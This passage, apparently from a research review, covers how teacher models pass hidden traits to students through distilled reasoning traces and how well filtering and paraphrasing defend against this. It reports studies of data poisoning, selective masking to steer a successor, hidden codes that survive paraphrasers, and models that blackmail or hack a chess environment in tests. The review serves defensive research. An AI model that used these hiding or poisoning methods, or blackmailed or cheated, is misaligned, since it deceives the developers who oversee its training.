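- **Cheating.** The researchers steered a teacher to hack a chess environment that it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its probabilities for number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

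Fine-tuning on reasoning traces normally uses only the sampled text, so the weaker results from the first two cases apply. But 4.5 million sequences are only about 180 million tokens, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set contained. The amount of data alone would therefore not prevent this kind of transfer, though a real set of traces would be much more varied than lists of numbers.

Evidence is mixed on whether students inherit conditional behaviour. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behaviour. That teacher had learned the rule weakly, following it in 18% to 64% of triggered cases, while the French-speaking teachers followed theirs in about 95%. Draganov and colleagues, however, produced students whose preference for Catholicism grew stronger when a question mentioned Reagan.

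It is unclear whether larger students are safer. Deletion students gained 34.3 points over the original model at 8 billion parameters, 29.3 at 14 billion and 16.2 at 32 billion. But in Draganov and colleagues' test of preferences for 30 public figures, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma student acquired more of the preferences than smaller ones did. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which passes on traits more easily than full fine-tuning does.

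## Filtering traces before training a successor

Developers filter model-written reasoning mainly for quality, removing wrong answers, unreadable text and technical faults. They can also add filters for unwanted behaviour. These filters usually check one example at a time, so they can miss a trait that depends on a pattern shared by many acceptable examples.

### What each kind of filter can detect

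DeepSeek, the K2 Team and the Ministral 3 team describe filters that mostly check answers, formatting and language. Developers can also screen for unwanted behaviour with keyword lists and model judges.

| Filter | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | A wrong final answer | How the trace reached a correct one |
| Language and readability rules | Mixed languages, loops, broken formats | Ordinary words in unusual proportions |
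| Keyword lists | Known words for a known trait | Synonyms, substitutes and indirect hints |
| Model judges | Visible content that fits a description | Traits nobody described, and signals too weak to show in one example |

A trace can teach a bad habit even when its answer is acceptable. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher model that favoured gambles and sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Student models learned this habit from the teacher's reasoning and answers, even when the training questions allowed either choice. No answer in that data broke a rule, so a filter for rule-breaking answers would have removed nothing. A reader looking for slanted arguments might still have noticed them in the traces.

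Keyword lists work when the unwanted pattern has a fixed form, like the "desired oververbosity" level in the K2 Team's data. They did not stop the deletion trait in Dang and colleagues' experiments, where the remaining plans contained no destructive words.

A model judge can recognise synonyms and indirect references, but it needs a description of what to look for, and even that may not be enough. Draganov and colleagues told a judge the favoured subject and explained the poisoning, but most of the preference survived the filtering.

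### When judges succeed

Judges do much better when the harmful examples clearly differ from the rest. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. For each of several ranking methods, the researchers then removed the 6,000 examples ranked most harmful and retrained the model.

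| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimated from gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge missed 163 risky examples, but the misalignment disappeared anyway. A filter therefore doesn't have to be perfect when the trait comes from examples that openly show it.

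The same methods mostly failed on habits from ordinary fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples for a habit generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use this combination less often. Deleting every bold marker from the data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

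Most of these habits probably did not come from the fine-tuning examples, since they also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Olmo 3 had already trained on a 100-billion-token mixture that included instructions and reasoning traces, so fine-tuning may only have made it act more consistently as an assistant, with the habits it already associated with that role. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint before that training.

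Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Training on coding problems alone did not increase it, filtering reduced it, and putting the flagged examples back restored it. Filtering can therefore remove a trait that fine-tuning teaches, but not traits that a successor has already acquired from model-written text in pretraining.

These experiments used LoRA and 1% of Olmo's fine-tuning data, so results at full scale might differ. Filtering gave a more encouraging result at a later training stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that Olmo 2 learned from such pairs. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest reduced the behaviour more than removing pairs selected using gradients or a judge.

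### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini

Traits in a production model can also come from the teacher. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026) investigates why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data works poorly as a remedy.

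They studied three hereditary traits. Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. They measured this with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. It also resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, where a model with access to a company's email learns of an employee's affair.

To find where the traits came from, the researchers compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts four times, each time with a different set of responses. One set was Olmo's original responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The prompts and the starting model stayed the same, so differences between the resulting models had to come from the responses.

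Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not with the other responses. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so they did not simply copy their teachers' behavior. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts, whichever model answered them, so it probably has a different cause.

The researchers had started with seven hypotheses about why a trait might survive filtering. The table gives the evidence for date confusion and blackmail.

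| Hypothesis | How the trait would survive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text from a teacher with the same starting weights carries the trait | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights |
| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
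| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining responses suggest an assistant that would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because changing only the responses changed the traits |
| Misleading prompts | The choice of prompts produces the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for the same reason |
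| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would leave the trait in place | Unlikely for the same reason |

The mild support for a persona comes from random mixtures of Gemini and Olmo responses. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, as one would expect if many responses each contributed a little, but blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini responses.

The most useful result for developers is that replacing Gemini's responses to a small group of prompts prevented unwanted behavior in the student more effectively than dropping those prompts. For 734 prompts, the response from Gemini or the Olmo data mentioned a date. The student showed date confusion when trained on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to all the others, but not when trained on Olmo's responses to those prompts and Gemini's to the others. When the researchers dropped the date prompts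 and kept Gemini's other responses, the confusion remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

If the date prompts are missing, the student has no direct example of how to respond to a 2026 document and has to generalise from Gemini's other responses. With replacement responses, it has hundreds of examples of different behaviour. Dropping data can also fail when several parts of a dataset are each enough to produce the trait. Blackmail increased when the researchers added Gemini's responses to just 89 safety questions that had led to a refusal.

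### A replication with open models

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced much of this without access to Gemini's training data. The experiments used 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. The students came from different model families than their teachers, which makes ordinary subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed in almost every run of the test. Training on its responses raised Nemotron-3-Super's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26.2%. Having Qwen3.5-9B answer those prompts instead lowered the rate to 8.7%, still well above Qwen's own rate of 2.0%. The trait did not pass to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in at most 1% of runs when it was the student.

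Conmy also found that filtering failed to keep a student model from learning political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen, while the Llama-3.2-3B base model denied about 1% before training on Qwen's responses. A judge found only four China-sensitive responses among Qwen's 20,000, but the Llama student still denied about 35% of the facts when these were removed. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the unfiltered data. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen supplied the answers and fell to about 5% when the more honest Gemma-3-27B did.

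*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a company study, found no such inheritance in American models trained on financial reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The teacher was 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, but its students were no more censored than the original American model. Conmy used prompts on many subjects and a base model as the student, while Yu and colleagues used a narrow subject and models that already behaved like assistants. Either difference could explain why the results differ. Traces on a technical subject may carry fewer of a teacher's political habits than answers to general questions.

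### Mild examples and signals with no visible content

A stricter judge can remove mild examples of a trait that an earlier pass missed, but it can't remove a signal with no visible content. Conmy tested strict filtering with negative emotion. Gemma-3-27B wrote the training responses, and a judge removed every response that scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion. The student, a Qwen base model, still averaged 0.68 on that scale, higher than a student trained on a Llama teacher's responses. The Gemma-trained student's distress was milder than Gemma's, and most of its scores above zero were low.

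Conmy then ran the judge three times and removed every response that any run had flagged. This raised the number removed from 1,011 to 1,988, but the student's score only fell to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Of the extra responses, 93% never scored above 2. Mild examples that the judge missed therefore probably explain little of the transfer, though repeated runs of one judge can all miss the same examples.

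Someone with a better description of the remaining signal may still be able to see it. A filter for blackmail would not flag a harmless role-play, even though role-play turned out to matter for blackmail. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content might carry the censorship, although almost none of that content mentions China. Conmy notes that a person had to guess the connection with role-play, and it is unclear whether an AI could find such connections automatically.

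The student might have learned from visible text in the responses that it was Gemma, and adopted Gemma's reputation for distress. To test this, Conmy removed every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and retrained the student. It no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as distressed, so the explanation failed the test.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

These filters all need someone to describe the trait first. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* introduced GradDiff, which looks for a trait without a description. They tested it on the poisoned Phantom Transfer datasets, in which a teacher secretly favoured Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Gemma-3-12B was both teacher and student, and each poisoned response had a clean counterpart.

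GradDiff uses differences between gradients. A text's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights. Two responses to the same prompt share much of their content, so much of their effect on the weights should also be the same. Subtracting one gradient from the other would cancel that common part and leave mainly the effect of the hidden preference. GradDiff then outputs labels for features inside the model, which a person can read as clues to the trait.

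GradDiff's labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, according to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary. These match the four subjects well, whereas the labels from ActDiff, a competing method, were less clearly related to them. But GradDiff's labels are only themes, so a developer who saw "US politics" would still have to work out that the student would favour Reagan.

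GradDiff does not remove the trait. To remove it, the researchers compared methods that require already knowing what the trait is. MAGIC estimates how a change in the training data would change the trained model. SwapMagic, the researchers' new method, chooses which poisoned responses to replace with clean ones. Without any removal, the student named the favoured subject 63% of the time. The table gives the rate after each method replaced 1% of the poisoned responses.

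| Method of choosing responses | Rate of naming the subject |
|---|---|
| Random | 61% |
| Model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing a well-chosen 1% of the responses therefore halved the effect. As in the Gemini study, replacement generally worked better than deletion. Some of that advantage came from adding clean data, since replacing random responses also helped.

A developer could not yet rely on these methods for real traces. They are expensive, and the researchers describe their test as unrealistically favourable. Real datasets also lack a clean counterpart for each response. A developer could have another model answer the same prompts, but the two sets of responses would then differ in every way the models do. The researchers' first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

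### How selection can carry a signal

Filtering changes what a student learns even when it doesn't change the wording of any example. Long and Paulo (2026) showed this in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, using training data that no teacher model produced. A short program generated uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999 as replies to 19,990 prompts. The researchers changed a student's favourite animal just by choosing which of those numbers to train it on.

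They first trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on all the numbers. They then estimated how much each number had pushed this student towards naming elephants. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on number $i$, and let $q$ be the gradient of a loss that is low when the model prefers elephants to other animals. Training on number $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes that second loss by about

$$-\eta\, q \cdot \nabla \ell_i,$$

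so a number with a positive score $s_i = q \cdot \nabla \ell_i$ pushes the student towards elephants. Over many random numbers, the pushes in the two directions mostly cancel. Suppose four numbers have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to zero. If training ignores the last one, the total becomes 3.

Finally, Long and Paulo trained a fresh copy of the model and masked the numbers with the lowest scores. The masked numbers stayed in the text, but training did not reward the copy for predicting them. The untrained model named an elephant 17% of the time.

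| Share of numbers masked | 1% | 10% | 27% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of naming an elephant | 22% | 50% | 80% | 92% | 83% |

Masking the numbers that favoured elephants cut the rate for elephants to nearly zero, while random masking left it between 18% and 21%. With 27% of the numbers masked, the same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

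Every version had the same text and differed only in which tokens were masked, so inspecting the text could not have revealed which animal the student would prefer. A developer who chooses among several correct traces could have a similar effect on the student. Keeping or dropping a whole trace gives less control than masking single tokens, because the tokens in a trace push the student in many directions, but small effects could add up over the many traces in a training set.

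Someone who controls a filter could therefore influence a successor without writing or changing any text. SwapMagic shows how strongly deliberate selection can affect a student model. Barlark reports that the researchers also ran the method in reverse, replacing half of a clean dataset with the poisoned responses it ranked as most effective. The student then named the favoured subject 66% of the time, slightly more than after training on the full poisoned set. When the same number of poisoned responses were chosen at random, the student never named that subject.

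An ordinary filter could have a weaker effect of this kind by accident. Suppose a model judge scores traces for clarity but gives slightly higher scores to those that resemble its own writing. Selecting traces by these scores would push the student towards the judge's habits as well as towards clear prose. Choosing at random among the traces that pass a simple check would avoid this, consistent with the result for random masking.

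A deliberate attack would require detailed knowledge of the training run. The most influential numbers differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same model. When Long and Paulo calculated the scores from the untrained model, masking raised the elephant rate only to 25–28%. They do not know why the method works as well as it does.

### Alternatives to removing examples

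Replacing the teacher on selected prompts has the best experimental support. It reduced date confusion and blackmail in the Gemini student, and it worked against blackmail and censorship in Conmy's experiments. But the developer has to know which prompts matter, and the replacement teacher may have unwanted traits of its own or give worse answers. A developer can sometimes avoid using an outside teacher. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own financial reasoning scored as well as one trained on reasoning from a more advanced Chinese model.

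Training a successor only on final answers removes any reasoning encoded in the traces from its training data. Traits can still pass to the successor, as they did in Conmy's experiments on negative emotion and censorship, where the teacher models wrote no reasoning traces. Leaving out traces would also make training less effective for reasoning models, since traces brought most of the improvement in Ficek and colleagues' coding experiments.

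Dilution with other data is less predictable. It weakened the Phantom Transfer preferences, and a commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests that clean examples actively push the student back toward its original behavior. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that dilution can strengthen a conditional trait. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When they added clean examples under a normal prompt, until only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt and did not change under the normal prompt.

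In the undiluted data, the cheating prompt appears in every example, so the student can learn cheating as part of the task rather than as a response to the prompt. Adding clean examples of the same task without that prompt makes the prompt the best predictor of cheating. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest at intermediate proportions of poisoned data. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the distinguishing feature from the poisoned examples.

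Developers who combine traces from several teachers could create the same conditions by accident if one teacher's examples all share a system prompt or format that the others lack. Using the same prompts and formatting for every teacher would remove the most obvious triggers, though a teacher's writing style might still act as one. A dataset that looks safe on its own therefore needs another check after the developer mixes it with the others.

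Provenance records would make these measures more practical. For each example, a developer could record the model that wrote it, that model's base, the system prompt and the filters the example passed. If a teacher turned out to have an unwanted trait, the developer could find all its examples and have another model answer the prompts. Perfect source labels removed all the risky advice in Rosser and Lee's test, without anyone having to judge the text. Without records of discarded examples, nobody can check whether a filter favoured one kind of trace. But provenance records cannot cover unlabelled model-written pages that enter pretraining from the web, such as the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found in its data.

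## Paraphrasing traces before training a successor

Unlike a filter, which can only keep or drop a trace, a paraphraser rewrites it, so the successor learns from different wording. DeepSeek had a language model rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style to make them more readable. As a safety measure, rewriting is supposed to remove any information hidden in a trace's original wording.

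### How rewriting removes a code

Suppose a teacher writes "so" for a 0 and "hence" for a 1. A rewriter can standardise the text by always using "so", or randomise it by choosing between the two words at random. Either way, the new word doesn't depend on the bit, so nobody can recover the bit from it.

This works only if the paraphraser ignores the original word. A language model sees the original sentence and may copy "hence" or replace it with something equally formal. Even occasional copying can matter across a training set. In the earlier example, a hidden bit makes 55% of traces use one word and 45% the other. If a paraphraser chooses between the words at random in nine traces out of ten and copies the original in the tenth, the split shrinks to 50.5% and 49.5%. The more common word's lead then equals the random variation at 10,000 traces instead of 100. But with DeepSeek-R1's roughly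 600,000 reasoning examples, the lead would be 6,000 and the variation about 775. Shrinking a tilt by a factor of $k$ multiplies the number of traces needed to detect it by $k^2$, and a large dataset often contains enough.

### How many bits get through

Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing as a defence against encoded reasoning in 2023 and measured how much hidden information survives it in single answers. In their test, an encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the bits. The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models, because the researchers wanted codes at least as good as any a model might learn.

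They tried six schemes. Two were adapted from watermarking methods that slightly shift a model's word probabilities. For the other four, they prompted a model to hide the bits in an invented acronym, in an age it gave for itself, in its opening sentence, or by a method of its own. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them.

If the decoder recovers a whole message of $n$ bits from a fraction $f$ of the answers, the capacity for long messages is about

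$$C \approx fn - H(f),$$

where $H(f)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $f$ and $1-f$. A 30-bit message that gets through 8% of the time therefore counts as about 2 bits. This somewhat underestimates the capacity, because it treats a partly recovered message as completely lost.

Some schemes could hide several bits in each answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them hid fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. Acronyms were among the hardest to remove, since a paraphraser that cannot distinguish real acronyms from fake ones may have to keep them. Penalising suspicious answers stopped the blatant acronyms, but a version that checked whether its own answers looked suspicious still conveyed about 2 bits.

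Roger and Greenblatt conclude that such a low capacity would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. This is convincing for a model that uses the code as working memory, because the model cannot build on steps that are usually lost. It is less reassuring for messages to a successor, because a teacher can repeat a message in many traces. Assuming four characters per token, DeepSeek-R1's average training example is about 21 kilobytes long. At 3 bits per kilobyte, each example could hold about 64 bits, and 600,000 such traces could hold tens of millions of bits.

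Paraphrasing reduced quality only slightly on mathematics questions but lowered the score on general instructions by 8%. The researchers also tried a context-aware paraphraser, which sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it. On mathematics, it kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. It did better than having GPT-3.5-Turbo write new reasoning with GPT-4's answer as a hint. However, the judge rated how good the mathematical reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct, so the scores do not measure how much a student would learn from the rewritten text.

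### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on two codes from each of the structural, syntactic and semantic channels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to write loan summaries that secretly showed whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to accept or reject applicants based on the summaries. The correct decision was to accept every English applicant and reject every Welsh one. Financial details alone predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time, but the fine-tuned model was right every time with the original summaries, so it must have been using the code.

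The original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code. A mild prompt instructed it to keep every detail and the structure while standardising the style. An aggressive prompt instructed it to disrupt formatting, word choice, sentence structure and special characters while keeping the content. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model still decided correctly, and how often a judge model found that a paraphrase preserved the content.

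| Channel | Code (English / Welsh) | Correct, mild | Correct, aggressive | Content kept, mild | Content kept, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Headings in capitals / lower case | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Structural | Numbered list / dashes | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Syntactic | "employment" / "job" | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Syntactic | Active / passive voice | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
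| Semantic | Neutral / sceptical, with invented gaps in the application | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Semantic | Education and occupation judged favourably / unfavourably | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| All six | | | | 97% | 84% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the code based on active and passive voice and left the other five largely readable. This may be because it was prompted to use a standard style but keep the same structure. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four structural and syntactic codes but left the semantic codes almost fully readable.

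The 38% for "employment" and "job" is well below the score expected from guessing, about half, which suggests that rewriting tended to swap the two signals rather than remove them. Reversing every decision would have been right 62% of the time. The fine-tuned model had learned the original code and could not adjust, but a successor trained on the rewritten text could learn the reversed code.

The aggressive paraphraser also introduced errors. It changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half" and relabelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure. Vaguer wording also hid some applicants' weaknesses. When Anwar and colleagues gave a separate decision model uncoded summaries before and after rewriting, its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applicants it should reject and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should accept. A similar error in a mathematical trace could make a step wrong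 but leave the final answer correct, so checking the answer would not catch it.

The researchers taught these simple codes with explicit examples. Mathematics probably offers fewer semantic choices than a loan assessment, and a code that arose during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. But such a code could also use several channels at once. The results show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a code, so a test based on paraphrasing could miss encoded reasoning.

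### Why a faithful rewrite keeps a semantic code

A better paraphraser would not solve the problem with semantic codes. Let $m(z)$ be the meaning of a text $z$, and suppose the hidden value depends only on that meaning, so that a reader who knows the code computes it as $g(m(z))$. A lossless paraphraser $P$ satisfies $m(P(z)) = m(z)$ for every text. It follows that

$$g(m(P(z))) = g(m(z)),$$

so the reader recovers the same value from the rewritten text.

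For example, if the solution counts the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, a faithful paraphrase must count them too. *Conceptual Steganography* (May 2026) also concerns messages hidden in a text's concepts rather than its wording.

Real paraphrasers lose some meaning, but not necessarily the part that carries the code. The aggressive paraphraser often lost exact figures and qualifications but left the overall judgement of the applicant clear.

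### What the paraphraser adds

The paraphraser chooses the words of the new trace, so the text may carry the paraphraser's statistical patterns. Gisler and colleagues found that these patterns can be enough to pass on a trait. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, 15 or 16 times each. A judge model removed any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

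In a second experiment, the sentences disparaged the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how often students named the animal as their favourite, compared with students of a paraphraser that had no system prompt.

| Animal and sentences | Neutral paraphraser | Animal-loving paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Eagle, unrelated | 18.9% | 30.1% |
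| Owl, unrelated | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Elephant, unrelated | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Wolf, unrelated | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Dolphin, disparaging | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| Eagle, disparaging | 13.5% | 26.3% |

The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. In an earlier version with a different paraphrasing instruction, preferences for dogs and flies did not transfer.

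Disparaging sentences worked about as well as unrelated ones. The paraphraser rarely softened the criticism. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases it rechecked, and the researchers found nine rejected paraphrases that weakened or reversed the original statement.

Word counts gave few clues. "Countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving model's paraphrases and once in the neutral model's, but comparing thousands of words will turn up some large differences by chance. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector mediates transfer through paraphrases, as it does through number sequences.

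In these experiments, the paraphraser had the trait and shared a base model with the student. The results show that a developer who has a teacher rewrite its own traces could pass on the teacher's traits in the new wording, but they do not show whether a trait survives rewriting by a neutral model.

### When only the prompt changes

Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing can suppress transfer. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi's team reworded the student's task prompt, so that it differed from the prompt the teacher had answered. Gisler's team kept the prompt the same and used paraphrases as the training text. The two results can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because they concern different parts of a training example.

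The earlier calculus argument suggests why a new prompt might weaken transfer, since it assumed that the teacher and student see the same prompts. If the student sees reworded prompts, its outputs have a different matrix of derivatives, $J'$, and the inner product of its first step with the teacher's change $d$ is no longer $\eta\,\lvert Jd\rvert^2$ but

$$\eta\,(J'd)\cdot(Jd + b),$$

where $b$ is the base model's output on the original prompts minus its output on the reworded ones. This can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. But if the rewording is slight, $J'$ is close to $J$ and $b$ is small, and most of the effect should remain.

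Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried rewording prompts with reasoning traces. Their teacher models solved GSM8K problems under a system prompt telling them to love an animal, and the researchers removed wrong answers and explicit mentions of the animal. The effect varied widely among five small models and was largest in Gemma-3-4B, whose probability of answering "wolf" rose from 3% to 57%.

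The researchers then had GPT-5 write 5,184 versions of the instruction on how to format the reasoning and answer, and randomly assigned one to each example. They didn't change the mathematics problem or the trace. Students still acquired the trait in many of the cases tested, as expected after such a small change.

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success changing the training itself, using a method they call liminal training. It adds a penalty when the student's token probabilities move away from the base model's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Across the five models, training with the penalty raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 0.85 percentage points instead of 3.3, and raised GSM8K accuracy by an average of 22.2 points instead of 23.0. In Gemma, however, the probability of "wolf"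 still reached 23%. The researchers could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in these models, so they did not learn whether the method prevents it.

### Choosing the paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt recommend a paraphraser weaker than the teacher, so that it cannot read a hidden message and deliberately keep it. Weakness has its own cost, because a weak paraphraser also overlooks more. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each notice an $n$-bit message in a fraction $q$ of answers, independently of each other, and the paraphraser removes every message it notices. The message gets through when the paraphraser misses it and the decoder finds it, which gives a capacity of about

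$$nq(1-q).$$

With 30 bits and $q = 0.5$, this is 7.5 bits per answer. A weak model may also recognise a suspicious choice without being able to replace it. For example, if a program contains an unusual large prime number, the paraphraser may be unable to generate another that works as well. The problem grows with the capability gap between the teacher and the strongest model that developers trust.

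A paraphraser is less likely to pass on a trait through its signature if its base model differs from the successor's. Blank and colleagues tested how specific these signatures are by steering one model towards a trait and measuring how well it then predicted text from another model with the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. But steering improved prediction between two OLMo models, one for general instructions and one for reasoning, so a different model from the same family may not be independent enough. None of these studies tested the direct remedy of having an unrelated model rewrite a teacher's reasoning traces before a copy of the teacher trains on them.

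The closest evidence is a test by Draganov and colleagues, in which paraphrasing by a model from another family weakened most of the preferences without removing them. A signature that depends on exact wording, as in the experiments that Hadley and Gultepe cite, may be easier to remove than one that depends on associations of meaning.

A developer could also divide the rewriting among several unrelated models. No single paraphraser's habits would then appear throughout the dataset, although habits that the models share would remain. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) explores a similar idea by training a student on the outputs of teachers that share a visible task but have different hidden preferences. Two of its teachers learned to write jokes, but one had a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles.

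A paraphraser can rewrite a long trace in short pieces or all at once. Using short pieces makes it easier to check each number against the original, but it keeps the steps in their original order and so preserves any code in that order. Rewriting the whole trace at once allows the paraphraser to rearrange the steps, but makes it more likely to drop a step that a later one needs.

The delay added by paraphrasing matters less for stored traces than for live answers, because no user is waiting for the output. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output would add about 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time.

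### Paraphrasing while the teacher is still learning

Paraphrasing can start earlier, during the teacher's training. Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points in a long trace, with the model continuing from the rewritten text each time. Only a few hidden bits could then pass from one part to the next. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how paraphrasing during reinforcement learning could also discourage a private vocabulary. If the paraphraser cannot interpret the model's jargon, it garbles the reasoning and the model earns less reward.

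The same pressure can favour codes that survive paraphrasing. Schulz cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models learned to exchange hidden messages despite a paraphraser. As a precaution, a developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will not survive the second. For the same reason, a developer who used a paraphraser while training the teacher should choose a different one to clean the teacher's traces.

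Schulz also describes a proposal by Kokotajlo that splits the work between two models. The first, the "mind", writes the reasoning. A paraphraser then produces several versions of that reasoning, and the second model, the "mask", writes an answer from the question and one of those versions. Training updates the mind and the mask but not the paraphraser.

This design could also help detect content damaged by paraphrasing. A correct answer from the rewritten reasoning suggests that the important steps are still there, unless the mask could have solved the problem without them. Most of the proposals in Schulz's roadmap have had little or no empirical testing.

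### Rewriting aimed at a suspected channel

If a developer suspects a particular code, they can change only the feature that carries it. For a structural code, a program can put every heading in the same case and every list in the same format, without the risk that a language model will alter a figure. For a word-choice code, the program can replace every "hence" with "so". This removes the signal completely, whereas a general paraphraser may keep some of the original words.

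To remove a semantic code, the developer has to change the meaning on purpose. In the loan example, the developer could delete the assessment of each applicant's education and occupation and keep only the facts, or have an independent model write a new assessment from the original application without seeing the first one. For mathematics, another model could similarly solve the problem again, but this loses the teacher's approach and possibly some of its skill.

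Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting the teacher's choices in the first place. An evaluator could penalise unusual examples when a standard one would do, or require that prime numbers come from a common cryptographic library. For code, strict style rules could fix the order of function calls and other optional details. Training under such rules would leave the teacher fewer places to hide information and the paraphraser fewer difficult choices to replace.

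## Training on paraphrased traces as a test for encoded reasoning

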